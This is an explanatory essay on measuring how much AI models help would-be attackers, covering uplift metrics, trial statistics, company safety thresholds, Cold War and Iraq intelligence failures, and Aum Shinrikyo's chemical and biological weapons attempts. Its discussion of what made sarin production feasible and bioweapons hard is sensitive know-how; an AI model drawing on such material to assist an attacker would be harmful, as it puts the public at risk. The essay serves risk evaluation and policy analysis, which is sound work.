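# How much AI helps would-be attackers: measuring uplift and telling intent from capability

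## What uplift, capability and intent mean

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes use the term mostly when discussing harm, such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or defraud people. Companies decide how tightly to guard a model partly by assessing these risks.

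A man tells a chatbot that he wants to attack people, asks for help and gets an answer. How much more dangerous is he than before he asked?

Nobody can tell from the exchange alone. His words are some evidence of what he wants. The answer shows compliance, which means that the model answered a harmful request, whether or not the answer added to what he could already do. It may have given him something he could have found in a minute with a search engine, something false, something true that he lacks the skill to use, or the one thing he was missing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) complains that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model, usually ends when the harmful text appears, and that the reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could manage by ordinary web search.

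### Capability, intent and opportunity

Capability is what an actor can carry out, given their skill, materials, money, time and helpers. Intent is what they mean to do, which outsiders have to infer from words and conduct. Opportunity depends on the actor's surroundings, such as whether a target is within reach and whether anyone is in the way. A guard at the door reduces opportunity but doesn't change capability or intent. A threat assessment is a judgement by an agency, company or expert of how likely and how able an actor is to do harm. It has to consider all three, along with the base rate, which is how common real attackers are in the population being examined. The same sentence typed into a chatbot deserves more alarm if one in ten of the people who type it go on to attack than if one in a million do.

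Defence analysts have long compressed the subject into the rule that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the rule to an article of 1958 by the political scientist J. David Singer, where it had a more careful form:

$$\text{threat-perception} = \text{estimated capability} \times \text{estimated intent}$$

Writing about Cold War disarmament, Singer proposed that the rival powers hand their weapons over to the United Nations instead of dismantling them. In the formula, this would reduce estimated capability to zero without changing intent. Greenhough notes that the Cold War threat instead disappeared because the other factor, hostile intent, went away when the Soviet Union fell. The weapons remained, and a threat that ends this way can return without anyone building new ones.

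Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either one is zero. A man who wants to kill thousands but has no means of doing so poses no threat of that kind, and neither does a skilled microbiologist who wishes nobody harm. A formula that added the two factors would give the microbiologist a high score for skill alone. If a chatbot only multiplies what people can already do, the man with no means still has none. He becomes a threat only if the chatbot gives him a capability he lacked.

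The formula has three weaknesses. In Singer's wording, both factors are estimates and the result is a perception, so it describes how dangerous a rival looks, which can differ greatly from how dangerous he is. Neither factor has a natural unit. The formula also treats capability and intent as separate, though each probably affects the other. Saperstein (1994) made this point about rival states in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, noting that arms-race models had followed military capability and newer models had followed hostility between nations, while common sense suggests that the two interact strongly. The same seems likely for an individual attacker. Someone with a grudge might decide to act because a plan suddenly looks feasible, or give up the idea after a discouraging answer. Experiments on uplift cannot easily detect this effect, because their participants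 are volunteers who intend no harm.

### For whom, against what, at which step, by what measure

Uplift concerns capability only, but people often use the word to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts three uses: the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves the term for harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. A claim of uplift is definite once it specifies the person, the baseline, the step and the measure.

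How a model helps depends on who is using it. A novice, someone without training in the field the attack requires, has the most to learn but is the least able to notice a wrong answer or carry out a right one. An expert may only save some time, but could complete the attack.

The baseline is what the person could do without the AI system, usually with search engines, books and ordinary software. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) did much to establish the demand for one. It concerns models whose developers publish the weights, the numerical parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as how much such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies such as web search already allow. They surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse,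 including disinformation, biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that in most cases past studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk. They thought this also explained why the debate had been so bitter, since the two sides were analysing different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

The requirement set by Kapoor and colleagues has held up better than some of their conclusions. In February 2024 they gave automated detection of software flaws as an example of low marginal risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that, given suitable tools and access, can independently find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to exploit them. Judging the marginal risk today requires making the comparison again.

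The definition also lets a company choose a baseline that makes its model's uplift look small. A new open model may add a great deal compared with a search engine but almost nothing compared with an equally capable closed model already on sale. If every company compares its new model with its competitors' latest, each can truthfully report a small increase while total uplift grows. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the companies.

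Vaccaro and colleagues extend the baseline requirement from open models to all advanced ones. They propose "harmful capability uplift" as a core safety measure and define it as the marginal advantage a determined user gains from a model over open documents, search engines and commodity software. They argue that developers should measure whether people can do more harm with a model, but mostly test whether it ever produces dangerous content.

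Uplift also depends on which step of an attack the AI helps with. Nearly every serious attack has several steps, and the bottleneck is the one that most limits the chance of success. Help with other steps adds little. For example, a better plan is of little use to an attacker who can already find a workable one but cannot obtain the materials. In biology and chemistry, a common candidate for the bottleneck is tacit knowledge, skill gained by practice that written instructions do not fully convey, just as a recipe does not fully convey how dough should feel. Only an experiment can settle whether a chatbot can pass on some of this skill by answering questions when the work goes wrong. OpenAI takes the possibility seriously. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, lists "skill-building" and "assistance with laboratory work" among the biological and chemical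 capabilities it tracks.

Uplift can be measured by success, quality, time, cost or the number of attempts, and these measures can give different results. Suppose a task succeeds one time in ten, and AI leaves that rate unchanged but lowers the cost of each attempt enough that a person can make five independent attempts instead of one. The chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 41%, but a study that recorded only success per attempt would report no uplift. Overstating uplift is at least as easy, since a person whose written plan gets higher marks from graders may be no closer to carrying it out.

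### Ratios and differences

Even with all of that settled, the same result can look alarming or trivial depending on the arithmetic. Absolute uplift is the difference between the success rates with and without AI. Relative uplift is their ratio. The numbers here are invented:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Extra successes per 1,000 people who try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
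| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 times | 0.2 percentage points | 2 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 times | 20 percentage points | 200 |

If the same number of people try in each case, AI adds a hundred times as many successes in the bottom row as in the top row. The top row still sounds worse when described in relative terms, because AI triples the chance of success there and raises it by half in the bottom row.

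A company or government deciding whether to release a model, or how much to spend on safeguards, should start with the absolute figure and multiply it by the number of people likely to try and the harm each success would do. A small absolute figure can still matter if that harm is large. If 50 people tried, the top row would mean 0.1 additional successes on average. That is negligible for a petty fraud, but for an attack that kills 10,000 people it means 1,000 expected deaths.

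The ratio is more useful as an early warning. A model that triples a 1 in 1,000 chance of success adds little risk, but if the next two generations each tripled it again, the chance would reach 27 in 1,000. Analysts also often apply a ratio from an experiment to the outside world, but they should be careful because the starting rate is different there. A factor of 1.5 measured at a baseline of 40% cannot hold at a baseline of 80%, since it would imply a success rate of 120%.

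The police officer dealing with the man from the opening example mainly needs to know how likely the man is to try and how likely he is to succeed now if he does. Both matter more to the officer than either figure. Someone who would succeed 60% of the time with AI was already dangerous at 40% without it.

Vaccaro and colleagues choose the ratio as their primary metric:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people alone}}$$

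The uplift ratio divides people's score with AI by their score without it, so 1 means no uplift and 5 means people do five times as well with AI. Its proponents like that it has no units, which lets them compare studies with different scoring systems, and they note that Anthropic has used it in its own studies. When people score zero without AI, the ratio becomes infinite. Proponents treat this as a flag for the most serious case, in which a person who could do nothing before can now do the harmful thing.

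The case for the ratio is weaker than it looks. Quality scores often have no true zero, so a plan that scores 4 out of 10 is not clearly twice as good as one that scores 2. The ratio also becomes infinite if some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, which can happen just because the group without AI was small. With a true success rate of 14%, a group of 20 would have no successes about one time in twenty. A threshold of 5, the suggested example of the smallest ratio worth worrying about, cannot be reached if the success rate without AI is above 20%, so a rise from 40% to 60% would go unnoticed. A study that reports both success rates lets readers work out whichever figure they need.

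### What an experiment can pin down

The cleanest way to get those two rates is a controlled trial, which assigns people at random to work with or without AI and compares their results. On average, random assignment spreads skill and motivation evenly between the groups, so a difference in results suggests that the AI caused it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists ways this can fail. People in the group without AI may use it secretly, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is, or the developer may update the model halfway through the trial. The baseline without AI has also become hard to reproduce, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results.

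Vaccaro and colleagues want another study arm in which the AI does the task alone. If it does as well alone as with a person, then the person only passed on its output, and their lack of training no longer protects potential victims.

A trial's result is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how imprecise it is. Suppose that 12 of 20 people succeed with AI and 8 of 20 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 10 to plus 50, so the result is consistent with AI helping a lot, not helping, or slightly hindering people. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true uplift. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to roughly 6 to 34 points.

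Describing the smaller trial as having found no uplift would be a mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same objection, and ask anyone who claims safety from such a result to show that the effect lies within limits set beforehand. They would also tolerate more false alarms than most scientists do, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than suspecting a harmless one. They accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and advise against strict corrections when a study tests many outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter limit of 0.5% for new causal claims. That limit suits scientists announcing a new effect, and the 5% limit suits safety testing, because a company about to release a model should not be able to treat a failure to meet the stricter limit as proof of safety.

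Trials are also poor at detecting rare successes. A trial needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 60%, but about 8,000 in each group for the rise from 1 to 3 in 1,000. Researchers can't run a trial that large on a difficult task, and they aren't allowed to run one on a real attack. They therefore use harmless stand-in tasks, usually single steps that a fair share of people can complete. It is uncertain how well these tasks predict success in a real attack. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a stand-in if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, which could leave almost three quarters unexplained.

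### How companies word their thresholds

The largest AI companies have promised to act on uplift. In their safety frameworks they name capabilities that they consider dangerous, and the safeguards they will apply once a model has them. The wording of the main misuse thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic looks like this when set against the choices above:

| Threshold | For whom | Baseline | What the model does | How much |
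|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "High" | "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | tools available in 2021 | helps create known threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI, cyber, "High" | no one in particular | existing limits on attackers | automates attacks, or the discovery and use of flaws | "removes existing bottlenecks" |
| Anthropic, known types of chemical and biological weapon | people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | none given | helps make or obtain weapons and deploy them | "significantly help" |
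| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | the best AI models of 2023 | replaces world-leading specialists, from design to deployment | "functionally substitute" |

The Anthropic rows come from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic (2026) explained that it had revised the novel-weapons threshold that May so that it more closely tracks the threat the company was worried about. The OpenAI rows come from its April 2025 framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, but the company still used it in September to judge Astra.

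OpenAI measures uplift against a 2021 baseline and Anthropic against a 2023 one. Fixing the year helps prevent each new model from looking harmless because it is compared only with the last one. The same product would show less uplift against Anthropic's baseline, because the best models of 2023 were already capable chatbots, while 2021 came before ChatGPT. OpenAI's "novice" already has some relevant technical background, so a trial with complete beginners would not test that threshold directly.

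Google bases its commitments on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk. Vaccaro and colleagues quote a commitment to track help with "high impact cyber attacks", where "high" is as open to interpretation as the other companies' adjectives. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April 2026 and added another class, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains (Google DeepMind, 2025).

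In the last column of the table, "meaningful" and "significantly" are not defined by a number, and neither is "material", which is used the same way elsewhere in the debate. A reader can't tell whether a rise from 1 to 3 in 1,000 would count, or a rise from 40% to 60%. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%, though that was before it rewrote its policy in February 2026. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

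In its defence, Anthropic argues that the field moves too fast for anyone to specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety and leaves the form of that argument open. This is a reasonable case for not specifying the tests, but it is less convincing about the size of the risk. A company can state what increase in the chance of a catastrophe it would refuse to accept before it knows how to measure that increase. Stelling and colleagues ask for such a maximum, expressed as probability and severity.

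Until companies publish such a figure, no trial result can by itself show that a model has crossed one of these lines, and each company must judge for itself. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of Google's policy, concludes that the April 2026 update improved the framework but that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

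## Government estimates of enemy weapons and plans

Governments had to judge what hostile people wanted and could do long before AI companies did. Many of their secret estimates are now public, so historians can compare what analysts wrote about an enemy's weapons with what the enemy turned out to have. Analysts were badly wrong in all five cases below. They underestimated the first Soviet atomic bomb, the Soviet biological weapons programme and Hamas, overestimated Soviet missiles, and both underestimated and overestimated Iraq.

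### The Soviet atomic bomb

Nobody in Washington seriously doubted that Stalin wanted an atomic bomb, but Soviet secrecy made it hard to find out how far his scientists had got. The CIA's analysts, many of them veterans of the American bomb project, relied instead on what they thought they could measure. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and the analysts knew how long each stage of building a bomb had taken the Americans.

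In October 1946 American intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the estimate became more precise but less accurate over the next three years. In July 1948 the CIA's director told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that the earliest "remotely possible" date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, its scientific leader, still thought in 1947 that the Soviets were ten years from having a bomb.

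The CIA repeated its estimated dates for the first Soviet atomic bomb on 24 August 1949, and the Soviets exploded one five days later. An American plane picked up radioactive traces of the test on 3 September. Burr (2009) recounts that CIA analysts produced another paper on 20 September that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb.

Western analysts wrongly assumed that the uranium ore they knew about was all the Soviets had. The Soviets were also mining usable deposits in the Urals, for which the analysts had only indirect evidence. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Only a nuclear programme could use that much calcium of that purity, and the shipments pointed to production of as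 much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that a programme of this size needed more ore than they believed the Soviets had, but they kept their ore estimate and concluded that the programme was going badly. When they raised the estimate in 1948, they increased the number of bombs they expected by 1955 but did not change the expected date of the first one.

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that October that the error was only "a few months". That was roughly right for the earliest possible date in the forecast, but the committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, which was almost four years too late. When a forecast gives both dates, its author can later cite whichever was closer.

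### Soviet biological weapons

The evidence on Soviet intent was misleading. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, three years after the United States had given up its own. According to an article in a journal of the CDC, the American public health agency, Soviet leaders did not believe the Americans would abandon these weapons and thought the treaty was worthless. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, a weapons research organisation that passed for civilian.

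Outsiders could see Soviet laboratories, but a country also needs laboratories to make vaccines. The only other visible evidence was a suspicious accident in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, as the National Security Archive records. The CIA blamed weapons research and the Kremlin denied it, according to The Spectator (1993). Western scientists disagreed. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson for years found the Soviet explanation of tainted meat plausible, but he later led the study that in 1994 traced the deaths to a plume from a military site.

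Western governments suspected a violation but had little idea of its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director according to the University of Maryland (2013), defected in 1992. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and production facilities working under civilian cover, plus five military ones. Analysts had inferred too much from the lack of visible weapons plants, since satellite photographs that can reveal a missile site don't show what a microbiologist is growing.

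The defectors from Biopreparat could describe what they had built much better than what the army meant to do with it, because even its managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions.

### Hamas before 7 October 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, never hid its hostility to Israel. But by 2023, Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas's leaders wanted calm on the border for the time being and that fear of retaliation kept them from attacking.

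As for capability, Bergman and Goldman (2023) reported in the New York Times article *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* that Israeli officials had obtained a document of about 40 pages that laid out the assault in detail. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division that guarded the Gaza border dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

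In February 2025, the Israeli military published its own inquiry into the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Its intelligence officers had expected, at worst, a ground raid at up to eight points along the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. More than 5,000 people crossed from Gaza that day, and the attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage.

The officers had compared the plan with what they knew of Hamas from earlier fighting and concluded that it was an aspiration. Two doubtful beliefs then supported each other. If Hamas didn't want a war, the exercise was probably for show, and if it couldn't carry out the plan, having the plan revealed little about its intentions. The exercise should have counted against both beliefs, since a group that practises an attack shows some interest in it and gets better at it.

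### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and within weeks it put the first satellites into orbit. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, exploited these successes, announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles. In June, CIA analysts accepted his claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011).

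American intelligence knew a good deal about the missile, because it could monitor test flights. It knew very little about how many the Soviets had put in the field. In December 1957 analysts thought that 500 might be operational as early as mid-1960. They later retreated from that, and in February 1960 the agencies agreed on the lower figures below, from which the Air Force dissented. Parkinson and Potter set them beside the numbers that analysts established later:

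| | Soviet launchers in fact | Agreed estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agreed estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The first Soviet missile flew well but was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and around 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the gap in missile programmes in fact favoured the United States.

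The 1960 estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, says in its foreword that its numbers rest partly on calculations of how many missiles Moscow would need for various purposes, such as crippling American bomber bases. The analysts calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 would severely damage those bases, but they rejected that figure as a forecast because reaching it would take a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. Much of their disagreement about missile numbers came from disagreement about Soviet motives. Most of them thought that Moscow wanted enough missiles to deter an attack or to strike first if it saw one coming. The Air Force thought that Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority", and so expected 880 launchers by mid-1964.

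British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and made better estimates of the intercontinental missiles, but worse estimates of the medium-range ones. This suggests that assumptions mattered at least as much as the lack of data. The US Air Force, which wanted funding for its own bombers and missiles, kept producing the highest figures, so institutional interest probably shaped some of those assumptions.

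The dispute ended because of satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax. By September 1961 the agencies, again except for the Air Force, estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers.

### Iraq, before 1991 and in 2002

Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, so by 1990 there was little doubt that he was willing to use weapons of mass destruction, but his nuclear capability looked modest. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities and reported nothing alarming. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary at the time, recalled in an August 2002 speech that analysts had told him Iraq was at least five and perhaps ten years away from a bomb.

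After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors found a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. American planners began the air campaign with two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), and inspectors later uncovered more than twenty. Analysts had assumed that the declared facilities were the whole programme. Few were looking for the uranium enrichment method Iraq had revived, which the Americans had used in the 1940s and then dropped.

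By 2002 the evidence of intent seemed even stronger, because Saddam had obstructed inspectors for most of the 1990s. Evidence of capability was thin, since the inspectors had left in 1998. That October, American intelligence agencies nevertheless judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including probably between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents, and that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgment.

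The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and that its nuclear programme had ended the same year. The group found no concerted effort to restart the programme. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to resume making such weapons once sanctions ended, and that he had maintained some ambiguity about Iraq's weapons to deter Iran. The analysts had therefore been roughly right about his intentions, but had relied on them in place of evidence that he had weapons.

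The Robb-Silberman commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. It criticised analysts for requiring proof that Iraq had disarmed instead of proof that it had weapons. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested almost entirely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

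### The errors that recur

The missile estimators and the Iraq analysts of 2002 both inferred capability from intent. Lacking evidence about weapons, they assumed the enemy had acquired what they thought he wanted. In Singer's formula, this counts the same evidence twice, because hostile words raise the estimates of both intent and capability. Khrushchev and Saddam both had reasons to look stronger than they were. Someone who boasts to a chatbot about a planned attack may have similar reasons, so the boast is poor evidence of skill.

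Inferring intent from capability is the opposite error. Soviet leaders made it when they assumed that the United States would keep biological weapons because it could make them. Israeli officers made it in reverse when they took a plan less seriously because they thought Hamas couldn't execute it. The reverse error is harder to avoid, since people do give up on things they can't do. But an actor who wants something badly may work at the missing capability for years, so an analyst who finds an infeasible plan should ask what would make it feasible and watch for those changes.

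Analysts also overcorrect for their last mistake. The Soviet atomic test in 1949 surprised everyone, and within about six weeks US Air Force intelligence was projecting that Moscow could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. Burr points out that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs even at the end of 1951. In Britain, Lord Butler's committee found the same pattern on Iraq in its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). British assessors had underestimated the programme before 1991 and then overreacted, and their worst cases tended to become the accepted view. Cheney used his story about the five to ten years to argue for confronting Iraq. The lesson of 1991 was that inspectors can miss undeclared sites, which was not evidence that Iraq had rebuilt anything since.

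The last error concerns missing evidence, which analysts took as proof in both directions. In the 1940s they knew of no large uranium deposits and concluded that the Soviets lacked uranium. In the late 1950s they found no missile bases and, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), decided that this could not be interpreted to mean that there were none. Either conclusion can be reasonable. It depends on how likely the search was to miss the weapons if they existed:

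$$\text{odds after the search} = \text{odds before} \times \text{chance of missing them if they exist}$$

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the weapons exist, and that a search never reports weapons that aren't there. If the search would miss real weapons half the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that they exist to 33%. If it would miss them one time in a hundred, the probability falls to about 1%.

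In 1961, American photographs of the Soviet Union were strong evidence against a huge force of intercontinental missiles, but weak evidence against a force slightly larger than the one they showed. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reported that by September, American intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put these missiles, and had found five confirmed or possible complexes. A force of 160 launchers, in the middle of the 1960 estimate, would need about 20 complexes of eight launchers each. If these were scattered at random, half coverage should have revealed about ten, and the chance of seeing five or fewer was about 2%. But one additional complex could easily have escaped notice.

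Parkinson and Potter describe how analysts made a version of this argument before the satellites. Drawing on American experience, the analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and they could not explain why they saw no signs of such a large programme. In Iraq, UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited several hundred sites over four months without finding stockpiles, which should have lowered confidence in the October estimate more than it did. Finding nothing is weaker evidence against a biological programme spread over ordinary-looking laboratories, because a search can easily miss all of it.

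### Whether failures are typical

One could object that these cases are famous because they went wrong, while accurate estimates rarely lead to official inquiries. Successful warnings can also go unrecognized. If Israel had reinforced the border in September 2023, Hamas might have called off the attack, and the analyst who gave the warning would have looked like an alarmist. Hindsight also makes the crucial document stand out. The public record doesn't show how many other enemy plans Israeli intelligence held that came to nothing, so it is hard to say how unreasonable the colonel was.

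I think the objection is right about frequency, and the files support it. The CIA office that missed Stalin's bomb also judged, despite considerable alarm, that Moscow was unlikely to attack the West, and Steury notes that later research has vindicated that judgment. The September 1961 estimate that dispelled the belief in a missile gap confirmed an earlier figure of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles. It also forecast 75 to 125 intercontinental launchers for mid-1963, and the true number was 91.

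Measuring how often analysts are right requires scoring a large set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) did this with 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts did well, and on the whole they were less confident than their record justified. Good overall accuracy can still hide poor results on secret weapons and surprise attacks, which probably make up a small share of the questions analysts answer.

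## Chemical and biological terrorism: what was feared and what was achieved

Terrorist groups are harder to assess than states. Even the analysts who misjudged Soviet missiles were assessing weapons that existed. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, pointed out in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that estimates of bioterrorism are almost purely hypothetical and rarely start from a particular group and what it can do. Few groups have made a serious attempt, so people on every side of the argument rely on the same few cases.

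### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse. He first said his followers would avert it, then that only they would survive it, and in the end he wanted them to bring it about. The nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, traces the last change to the parliamentary election of 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By then its members had murdered a follower who wanted to leave. They had also murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son.

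The cult had ample resources. In 1995, staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations estimated that it had more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, about 10,000 of them in Japan. It deliberately recruited scientists. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology.

Most of what outsiders know about the weapons work comes from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. His team interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row, and published *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) through the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned key members in detail about the biological programme, because it had hurt nobody.

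The cult seriously tried to make two biological weapons, botulinum toxin and anthrax. Danzig's team estimated that the cult made 450 metric tons of liquid that was supposed to contain the toxin. Mice exposed to the liquid stayed healthy, and so did a cult member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. The leaders released it anyway in 1990, near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. The anthrax attacks of 1993 also harmed no people, though they may have harmed some birds and pets. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism.

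The cult killed people with the nerve agent sarin, which it released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the toll of the two attacks at 20 dead and thousands ill. That was far less than the cult wanted, but Danzig's team concluded that its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack showed.

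The authorities had several chances to anticipate the subway attack. When the cult released its anthrax material from the roof of a building in a residential area, neighbours complained about the smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack. According to a newspaper column quoted by Wittes (2011) in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, the police also had evidence of chemical weapons production but could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. In the United States, a senior law enforcement official told Senate staff that "they weren't on our radar screen".

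Even careless policing disrupted the cult's weapons work, though. In the autumn of 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid to follow and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police didn't know about.

Even a good analyst might not have reached the right answer. Danzig's team found the programmes hard to reconstruct even afterwards, and thought a partial understanding at the time would probably have misled people. An analyst who learned about the harmless releases in 1993 could reasonably have called the cult incompetent, but it attacked Matsumoto the next year.

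### Proof that it is easy, or that it is hard

After the Tokyo attack, Senator Sam Nunn called a terrorist attack America's "top national security threat for years to come", according to The Spokesman-Review. A religious sect unknown to American intelligence had made a nerve agent and used it on commuters, and had also been working on biological weapons. The argument was that if a yoga school could do this, many other groups could too.

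Leitenberg drew the opposite lesson. The cult had money, scientists and years to work with almost no interference, advantages that few terrorist groups will ever have, yet its biological weapons did not harm anyone.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the cult's chemical and biological programmes are considered separately, because the subway attack is evidence about chemical weapons and the failures are evidence about biological ones. Danzig attributed the difference to the skills involved. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's chief biologist knew viruses but had little experience with bacteria. Danzig's team also found that the equipment and materials for the chemical work were easy to buy.

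Analysts still disagree somewhat about how likely another group would be to fail with biological weapons as Aum did. Bleek attributes Aum's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. If he is right, a more careful group might do better. He also calls the failure overdetermined, because the cult would have faced several more obstacles had it overcome the one that probably stopped it. Danzig's team warned against taking any comfort from failed attempts, because the cult had kept trying through accidents and fiascos until something worked. Asahara himself came to believe that the Americans had exaggerated the power of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

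### Al-Qaeda and the anthrax letters

Al-Qaeda's leaders took the American warnings more seriously. In an April 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how simple they were to produce. He added that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to start.

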